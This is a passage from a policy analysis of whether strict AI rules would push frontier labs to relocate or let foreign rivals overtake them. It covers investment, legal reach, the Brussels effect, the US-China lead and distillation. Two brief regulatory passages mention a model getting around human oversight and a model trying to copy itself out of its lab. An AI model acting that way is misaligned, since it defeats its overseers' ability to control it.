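A stem-cell scientist could move alone because foreign universities already had the microscopes and incubators, but an AI researcher who wants to train frontier models needs an employer with hundreds of thousands of chips, and few such employers exist outside the United States. Bush's policy only withheld one source of money, though, and a rule that stopped training runs altogether would give researchers a much stronger reason to leave. The collaboration result seems the most likely to carry over to AI, since a lab with foreign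 offices can shift a project between colleagues without asking anyone to emigrate.

### Would American money follow?

Investors can follow a lab abroad more easily than its staff can, because they don't have to move. The main question is whether the lab could still raise as much money after moving.

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That could pay its staff for years, but it would not cover its compute. After the company published its plans for a stock market listing in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it held.

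Much of the labs' funding comes from the companies that supply their chips. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Rijo reports, and Amazon and Google also own stakes in it. About 47 per cent of its 2025 sales went through partners such as those two, and about two-thirds of its revenue came from the United States, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Amazon and Google also run data centres in other countries, so they could serve a lab in London too, if the US government allowed it.

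Gulf investors are the obvious alternative to American ones. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and was one of the first backers of Stargate. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. Such investors might welcome a lab that trained its models in the Gulf, but they have invested without requiring this. They also probably could not replace American investors at a lab that needs $800 billion.

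### What a New York listing shows

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before first selling shares to the public, lists San Francisco as the company's main office and Delaware as its state of incorporation. The listing would make Anthropic subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and its revenue is too high for the exemption many newly public companies get from the auditor's report on internal controls.

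The cost is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Even the $5.9 million that the largest companies averaged in Section 404's first year would be 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In return, Anthropic gets access to the world's largest pool of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX could each go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on an American exchange.

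Anthropic is also applying while in open conflict with the American government. In February, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is fighting the label in court. Anthropic would therefore be a good candidate to list in London if hostility from Washington were enough to drive a lab there.

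This is still weak evidence that a strict AI rule would leave labs where they are. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't delay model development, and Anthropic would have to comply with it even if it trained every model in Norway. An American listing doesn't require an American headquarters either. Arm, the British chip designer, chose Nasdaq over London in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. Access to American capital therefore gives a lab much more reason to comply with American securities law than to stay in the United States.

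Anthropic warned investors that stricter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions develop and release products faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). This is a warning about leakage rather than a threat to move. Anthropic also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The warnings are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

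### Whole teams, departures or new hires?

A whole lab moving abroad is the least likely outcome. Most of its staff would have to agree to move at about the same time, even though many other employers in their current city would gladly hire them. A small team moving is more plausible, especially to an office the lab already has.

Some researchers will leave regardless of AI rules. So far, immigration rules are a more obvious cause of departures. Anthropic told investors that limits on immigration could hurt its recruitment and that its public positions on AI policy could expose its employees to visa measures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). But researchers who leave one at a time usually join another employer, so they spread a lab's knowledge without moving the lab.

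Labs are most likely to hire new people abroad rather than move existing staff. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to tighter H-1B limits by employing more people in their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, China and India. A lab that doubled its staff in a year and placed half of the new hires abroad would have a quarter of its staff outside the country by the end of the year.

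Export controls could make it harder for a lab to move its research abroad. Zhou notes, citing Anthropic's filing, that some foreign employees may need government authorisation to see controlled technology or source code even inside the United States. The US government could extend those rules to more of what a lab's foreign offices do, which would make a research team in London much less useful.

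Hiring researchers in London also wouldn't free a lab from an American rule on training while its chips stayed in Texas, because the training would still happen in the United States. It would make moving the training abroad later easier, however, because the lab would already have a capable team there and would only need to find chips.

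## Can a lab escape a country's rules and still sell there?

A lab that moved its training to Finland or its researchers to London would still need customers. Under a market-based rule, which applies to any lab selling in the country, it would have the same options as before: comply, offer local customers a different version or stop selling to them. A purely market-based rule therefore gives a lab no reason to move. The main AI laws are market-based to different degrees.

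### Who the laws cover

The EU AI Act has the clearest wording. Its *Article 2* covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, left this wording unchanged.

The Act applies more broadly to AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models. It covers foreign companies whenever "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a firm in Singapore used such a system to rank job applicants for a German employer, the Act would apply even if the software ran only in Singapore.

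Training a model in Europe does not seem to be enough to trigger the Act's duties on general-purpose models. A lab could train in Finland, sell only to Americans and place nothing on the EU market.

California's *SB 53* (2025) instead applies to any "frontier developer", which means anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definition mentions neither sales nor California, and the Future of Privacy Forum rightly found no territorial limit in it. Read literally, it would cover a lab in Seoul with no connection to California. But California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A court would probably want some connection with the state, such as customers or staff.

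New York's amended RAISE Act, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model developed in Texas is covered once the lab offers it to New Yorkers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, this limit, which California's law lacks, could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with trade between states.

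| What the lab does | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains elsewhere, sells locally | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Trains locally, sells only elsewhere | Mostly does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Trains elsewhere, uses the model only in its offices elsewhere | Does not apply | The text covers it, but courts might not | Does not apply |

Scott Wiener dismissed warnings that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California as a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. He argued that the bill would still cover a company that served Californians from somewhere else.

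Wiener was right that a lab that moved to Nevada but kept its Californian customers would still be covered. But he did not address the other half of Zoe Lofgren's warning, which OpenAI had quoted, that companies might "simply not release models in California". That would have avoided a rule about sales, but it would have been awkward. Any large American company that buys AI for its staff probably employs some people in California, so a lab would have had to exclude those employees or risk losing the whole contract.

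### Would labs follow the strictest rules everywhere?

A company that must follow a strict rule in one large market sometimes finds it cheaper to follow it everywhere. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, as Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in a summary of their research on AI regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels effect. If it holds for frontier AI, a lab would gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because it would follow the strict ones there too.

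In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) sets out Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied similar conditions to a draft of the AI Act a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Condition | What it means | Siegmann and Anderljung on AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies would lose too much by leaving | The market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it |
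| Regulatory capacity | The government can write good rules and enforce them | High, and customers may see compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy |
| Strict standards | The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | The EU's rules are likely to be especially strict |
| Inelasticity | Companies can't easily shift the regulated activity to another market | Demand for some AI products would hold up even if rules made them costlier or worse |
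| Non-divisibility | Separate versions would cost more than one version that follows the strictest rules | True of some AI products but not others |

Rules on selling products are harder to escape than rules on selling shares because customers don't move with the seller. Small companies that wanted to avoid Sarbanes-Oxley could look for other investors in London, but a lab that moves to Dubai would still have to sell to its European customers in Europe.

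Siegmann and Anderljung expected most large companies to stay in the EU. But if the rules made AI products much more expensive or less useful, Europeans might buy fewer of them. As the EU market shrank, more companies would leave it or sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

They also considered companies that would stay but build a separate product for Europe. This could require early forking, their term for changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. A company that already has a compliant version can avoid that cost by selling it everywhere. They thought companies were most likely to do this for requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They also thought that developers of general-purpose models might want products built on their models to meet European requirements by default.

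A frontier lab's cost of making a separate version for one market depends on whether a rule covers how the lab makes the model or what users receive. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. A lab also can't limit tests of whether a model helps people build weapons to Europe, because the same model is tested once for every market. But it can vary filters, features and release dates by country at little cost, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld products from the EU while offering them elsewhere.

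Alex Engler was more sceptical about the Brussels effect. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he expected a strong effect on physical products such as medical devices, because a factory saves money by running one production line for every market. Software is easier to vary, and he thought the effect there depended on how connected the product was. LinkedIn's algorithms use data from a worldwide network, so the company would find it hard to follow European rules only in Europe. But a developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client could comply for its European clients and skip the expensive parts for everyone else.

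A lab can serve every country with one frontier model, like LinkedIn's network, but put different software around it in each. Engler was writing about narrower systems, so his analysis is only a rough guide, but it suggests that European rules on testing and security would affect a lab's work worldwide more than rules on what a chatbot may do.

He also cites research arguing that governments have little to gain from competing for AI companies through regulation, partly because moving those companies is so expensive. The argument applies whether a government offers lax rules or clear ones.

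A stricter jurisdiction can also weaken its rules to match a milder one. New York's original RAISE Act would have barred labs from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. It would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March 2026 New York removed the ban and the audit, bringing the law closer to California's, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, Cooley reports. Labs could have followed the stricter version in both states, but it never took effect.

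### Playing governments against each other

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that any one government's AI rules will become the world's standard in the next few years. They describe regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule and companies decide whether to obey or evade it. If companies evade it, the government can tighten enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the result too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China because of its censorship laws.

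Governments compete for investment, so companies can point to a laxer country when they lobby a stricter one, without moving anything. *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) argues that governments must either tolerate differences between their rules, which companies exploit, or each insist on their own rules, which creates a patchwork that makes AI more expensive to develop. Countries with similar interests may agree on common rules, but Lancieri and his coauthors expect national rivalry to get in the way.

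Lancieri and his coauthors argue, for example, that technology firms captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the EU's privacy law. That regulator had the leading role because many of those firms have their European headquarters in Ireland. A frontier lab would find this harder under the AI Act, because the EU's AI Office, rather than a national regulator, supervises general-purpose models. A lab could still lobby in Brussels, and Lancieri and his coauthors think that the French lab Mistral has already influenced the EU's rules this way.

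For a market-based rule, this kind of bargaining is a more realistic concern than relocation, because a lab can use another country's laxer rules as an argument while its researchers stay in San Francisco.

### What a lab would lose by leaving a market

The United States is the most important market for a lab to keep. It supplied about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue, according to the Eastmoney figures, which leaves at most a third for the EU and everywhere else combined. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the American share was still two-thirds, leaving the United States would have cost Anthropic about $11 billion in those three months.

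The fines under the state laws are tiny in comparison. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic took in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, about every eight minutes. It would take about 23 minutes to bring in New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation. If Californians accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's American revenue, withdrawing from the state for three months would have cost about $1.1 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum fine.

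The EU's largest fine, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would be about $390 million for OpenAI, based on the reported 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion that Cape Fear Advisors cite in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lab that makes more than 3 per cent of its sales in the EU would lose more revenue in a year by leaving than it would pay in that fine. If the EU provided 10 per cent of OpenAI's sales, leaving would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

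A lab that left Europe would lose less than its revenue there, since it would no longer pay to serve those customers. If OpenAI spent half its European revenue on serving them, leaving would cost it about $650 million a year, still well above the maximum fine. But a regulator can fine a company more than once, so a lab that couldn't comply at all might eventually lose less by leaving.

Compliance is probably cheaper than either. A lab that employed 200 people to comply with European rules, at $500,000 each, would spend $100 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A careful lab would do much of that work anyway, such as testing models and protecting them from theft.

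On these numbers, a lab does better by complying with the current rules than by withdrawing. The comparison would change for a rule that blocked a lab's best model, because the lab would lose that model's income whether it complied or withdrew.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

A market-based rule has nothing to act on while a lab keeps a model for its own use.

The EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market. A lab could therefore train a model in the UAE, use it there for a year and then launch it in Europe. The Act's duties on sellers would apply only from the launch, so they could not prevent a theft or accident before then.

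Labs that signed the EU's Code of Practice have accepted some duties that begin earlier. They have to protect their models against outside thieves and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab, and they may need stricter security as a model moves through development, according to Kodama and Chen. These duties help with models intended for European customers, but it is much less clear that they would help with a model the lab never intended to sell in Europe.

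The American state laws go further on internal use. In California, a large lab has to explain in its published safety framework how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The lab also has to send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, by default every three months. The New York State Senate's text has similar requirements. But neither law limits what a lab does with the model, and New York's doesn't apply if the lab develops and operates the model entirely outside the state and doesn't offer it there.

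A lab could also sell a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one that it doesn't sell, a technique known as distillation. The original RAISE Act would have covered distilled models, but the amended one covers only models that exceed the 10^26 threshold themselves. If a lab kept its largest model in Texas and sold New Yorkers a distilled one below the threshold, the act would cover neither. California's law would still apply to the large model if the lab had enough connection with the state.

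This gap is the main weakness of market-based rules. They work well against dangers that begin when customers get access, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon, but poorly against those that begin inside the lab.

### Free downloads and companies out of reach

A lab that publishes its model's weights loses control of who uses the model, because anyone can download and run it. A licence that excludes Europeans, like Meta's, can't physically stop them from downloading a copy that someone else has posted.

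A lab that offers a powerful open model in the EU still has safety duties under the AI Act, because the Act's open-source exemption in Article 2 covers AI systems, not models. But a regulator can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the lab has no presence in Europe and takes no money from Europeans, the regulator may also have nobody to fine.

Enforcement is difficult even against companies that do business openly. Lancieri and colleagues observe that governments often lack the technical skill or political will to stop companies from evading their rules, especially when they need another country's help. Non-compliant products then stay on the market and compete with compliant ones that cost more to produce.

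European privacy regulators have had trouble enforcing their rules against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that collected photographs of Europeans from the internet. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

The leading American labs, by contrast, have assets and income in Europe that regulators can pursue. OpenAI, for example, has an office in Dublin and sells subscriptions across Europe. A lab that deliberately gave up such ties would lose most of its European revenue.

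Regulators could put pressure on the businesses that connect a foreign lab to its customers, such as cloud providers, if the law lets them. New York's law doesn't treat companies that only use or host someone else's model as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a foreign lab ignored the law, New York could not enforce the act's developer duties against a bank that used the lab's model or a cloud company that hosted it.

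### Small markets and foreign governments

A small country has far less leverage than the EU. A country that provided half a per cent of OpenAI's sales would have brought in about $65 million in 2025. A lab facing $100 million in extra compliance costs there would do better to leave.

A small country could keep labs from skipping its market by copying a larger market's rules, since labs that already follow them would have little extra to do. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the EU's rules to spread partly for this reason. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* suggests that a few American states that move early could also set the standard for everyone. But a small country that wanted stricter rules than any large market would have to accept that some labs might skip it.

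Foreign governments may also object when a large market's rules reach their companies. Crum writes that after Donald Trump's re-election, the American government identified closely with the interests of American technology companies and pushed back against the EU's digital rules and penalties. By August 2025 this pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act.

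The Commission kept the Act's reach over foreign labs when the EU amended it in 2026, but the amendments allowed lighter duties on some high-risk products that other EU laws already regulate. It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to that change.

A lab that objects to another country's rules on AI sold there benefits more from a powerful home government than from a lax one. The US government can threaten the EU with consequences that the UAE can't, so an American lab that moved to the Gulf could lose its most useful ally against European regulators.

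## Could the frontier shift abroad without any lab moving?

The frontier could shift abroad even if the United States passed a strict rule and every lab stayed and obeyed it. If the rule slowed the labs down, foreign rivals could catch up and overtake them. This would be leakage, not regulatory flight, so the ties that keep a lab in place would not prevent it.

Many opponents of regulation worry most that the frontier will shift abroad in this way. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm fought SB 1047, called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. On this view, the winner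 gains lasting military and economic power, so even a few months matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this argument also benefits the people who make it, since they invest in AI companies or run them.

In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Zach Stein-Perlman breaks the worry into questions that researchers can study separately. The main ones are:

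- How much would the rule slow American labs? If they already do what it requires, it won't slow them, but it won't add much safety either.
- How far behind are foreign labs, and can the United States deny them chips?
- How much does American progress help them, for example through published research?
- How much safer are American labs than their rivals?
- Would Washington repeal the rule if the lead started to disappear?

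Stein-Perlman uses "China" to mean any foreign state, but China itself is the only country close to the frontier. He guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading labs much.

### How much would a rule slow the labs?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the best-known estimate of what AI safety laws would cost labs. He considered laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, starting with the cost of testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. He put this at $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do such tests. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent.

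People at the labs told Alexander that delay, complexity and staff time would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

He also assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. Adding 2 per cent to American labs' costs would reduce the compute advantage from 10 times to 9.8. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, that reduction would shorten it by three to six days.

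Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, objected in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon) that compliance work slows down everyone around it, which he called "coordination friction". He estimated that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but slows the business by far more than 2.5 per cent.

Alexander replied that he had already allowed for this friction in his 1 per cent by multiplying the cost of testing by ten. In Strange Loop Canon's comments, Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 per cent as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but argued that friction limits how fast a company can work, so its effect could be much larger than its cost.

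Neither Alexander nor Krishnan has measured the effect. Alexander relied on what a few insiders told him, and Krishnan gave no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. The disagreement probably doesn't matter much for disclosure laws. Even if the true cost were 10 per cent, five times Alexander's estimate, the same calculation would give a loss of between two weeks and a month.

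Alexander's estimate does not cover stricter rules, and he accepts that these could one day slow American AI substantially. A regulator that can hold back a finished model could delay a lab by months, so the size of the American lead matters more under such rules.

### How large is the lead?

In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

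CAISI adapts its method from school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then compares when American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its own tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. On one of these, which involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did worse on an unseen coding test than its developer's claims suggested. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but tests are harder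 to game when developers haven't seen them.

Other estimates from before July 2026 were similar or somewhat lower.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

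Epoch AI's figures in the first row compare countries. Its other figures, and the British ones in The Decoder, compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models whose weights labs keep private. These comparisons are still a reasonable guide to China because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Five weeks after Sacks's warning, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI concluded that China had caught up.

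Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models managed to run their own code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

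*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, says that Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months, so the five-point gap would be about two and a half months.

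The gap therefore seems to be about two to eight months, depending on the skill. Sacks's figure was reasonable when he gave it but is now probably too high for general ability. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance difference at about 3 per cent, but a percentage can't show how long the gap would take to close. All these estimates also compare released models, so they miss any lead labs have in models they use only internally.

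### A rule that delays every release by eight weeks

Suppose a regulator tests every new American model for eight weeks before its release, twice the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators. Suppose also that an American lab would otherwise release a model every 26 weeks, and that its Chinese rival advances at the same speed without such a rule. The table shows what happens to the American lab's lead if it starts at eight months (35 weeks) or at two and a half (11 weeks).

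| | Lead of 35 weeks | Lead of 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains its next model during the tests | Falls to 27 weeks and stays there | Falls to 3 weeks and stays there |
| The lab can't start its next model until the tests end | Gone by the fifth release | Gone by the second release |

The lab loses the eight weeks only once if it can keep training. If it has to stop, it loses another eight weeks with every model, and even the longer lead disappears in a little over three years. Whether the delay holds up later work therefore matters more than how long it lasts. A regulator could reduce the loss by testing early versions of a model during training.

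Even in the first case, the lab would earn less from each model. Some customers might use a Chinese model instead. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, according to a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The lab could still use the new model internally during the tests, so its own research would lose much less than its customers would.

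### Do Chinese labs advance by copying?

The example assumes that the Chinese lab's progress doesn't depend on the American lab's. But if the Chinese lab learns by copying American models, a rule that delays their release will also delay the copying. If it depended entirely on copying, the eight-week rule would leave the gap unchanged.

Chinese developers copy, mostly by distilling American models. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation, though not specifically of American models. Many companies elsewhere also use distillation, which isn't illegal,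 but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

SCSP reports that Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. These counts are Anthropic's.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. The House report found that much of it rests on capabilities taken from them, and a US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores can't distinguish them from gains made by copying.

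The best evidence comes from American labs' attempts to stop distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. One delay, reported by an anonymous source, is weak evidence, but it suggests that Z.AI relied partly on the output of American models. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size, so the company wasn't relying on copying alone.

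Copying is also a poor way to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If American labs stopped altogether, Chinese labs could probably catch up, but they would then have to continue at their own pace.

The pace of foreign labs still matters, and some safety rules might slow it. Stein-Perlman notes that limits on publishing research or sharing model weights would slow foreign labs more than American ones. Alexander makes a similar point about security, noting that SB 53 requires labs to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft.

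### Chips may matter more than safety rules

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips at large scale in foreign data centres. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the company cited by The Business Times. A safety rule would have to add at least six months between American labs' major releases to slow them as much.

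Selling China more chips could shrink the United States' lead far more than the safety laws in Alexander's estimate would. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of better chips.

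Alexander therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip exports, and names Sacks as an example. This shows that some people apply the race argument unevenly, but the argument could still be right.

Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about whether China is racing. Alexander thinks the Chinese government accepts being a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan considers this too convenient. He notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government can redirect money quickly when its priorities change. Alexander himself expects China to solve its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, and says the race argument would then be stronger.

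### Is a short lead worth the risk?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, rejects the idea of giving up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation a lot, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

He thinks all three are false. AI spreads so quickly that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that dropped its rules would therefore give up lasting protection for an advantage of a few months. Clear rules can also reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Unregulated models could help anyone, including the country's rivals, make a bioweapon or spread disinformation. Each government that drops its rules gives the others a reason to do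 the same, and everyone ends up less safe.

Abiri's evidence for the first assumption is weaker than it looks. On the general index that SCSP uses, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, but widened to about 9 by November 2025. On the second assumption, he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and developing a cleaner car engine is not much like delaying an AI model.

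A short lead may also be valuable. Krishnan describes a possible future in which AI systems start to improve themselves and the first country to reach that point gains a permanent advantage. If China were close behind, a rule that caused a two-month delay could be a disaster. Abiri responds that racing in these conditions makes it more likely that someone deploys a system nobody can control. That is a good reason for both countries to slow down, but it doesn't show that one should slow down alone.

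If AI turns out to be more like electricity, a lead matters much less. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that Thomas Edison's early success didn't give the United States any great advantage, and that every developed country now has electricity. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to become extremely powerful soon, and those people also have the most reason to worry about its safety.

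### China regulates AI too

China regulates generative AI, though the race argument often treats it as a place without rules. Its main regulation, in force since August 2023, requires companies to train models on lawfully obtained data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

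The Chinese regulation is in one way stricter than American law, which doesn't require a lab to get approval before releasing a model. But it is a market-based rule that exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so it does little to slow training. It is also aimed more at political speech than at cyberattacks or weapons.

In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, so the results don't directly compare American and Chinese safeguards. They do support Stein-Perlman's impression that leading American labs are much safer than Chinese ones. If that's right, a rule that let Chinese labs take the lead could make the world less safe even if it made American labs safer.

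### Would an agreement with China solve the problem?

Stein-Perlman thinks international coordination would mostly avoid the problem. In the example above, if China also held back its models for eight weeks, the American lead would stay the same. Even Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China would sign.

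Talks in 2026 have not come close to this. In July, US officials meeting Chinese regulators in Chengdu complained about distillation. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

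Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

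None of this requires either country to delay a model. An incident channel could still help, because a government that learns of a serious accident abroad may be more willing to accept limits at home.

A real agreement between the United States and China to slow down would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Chips that report their location would help, and Alexander notes that they would also make smuggling harder. Beijing might not want an agreement, though, because China would stay behind if both countries slowed down equally. It could ask for more American chips in return, which would help its labs close the gap later.

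## Which rules would give a lab most reason to leave?

A rule that slows American labs can help their rivals even if nobody moves, but only some rules would give a lab a reason to move as well. A lab gains by leaving a country only if

s × C > M + L

- C is what the rule costs the lab each year, including the profit it loses when models come out late.
- s is the share of that cost that the lab would escape by leaving. It is 0 if the rule would still apply in full and 1 if the lab would escape it completely.
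- M is the cost of moving, spread over the years in which the lab expects to benefit.
- L is the yearly profit the lab would lose because some customers, suppliers and staff did not follow it, or charged more if they did.

This example uses round, invented figures because no lab publishes the real ones. An American lab has revenue of $100 billion a year, two-thirds of it from American customers. It spends half its revenue on serving customers, so each $1 of lost sales reduces its profit by 50 cents.

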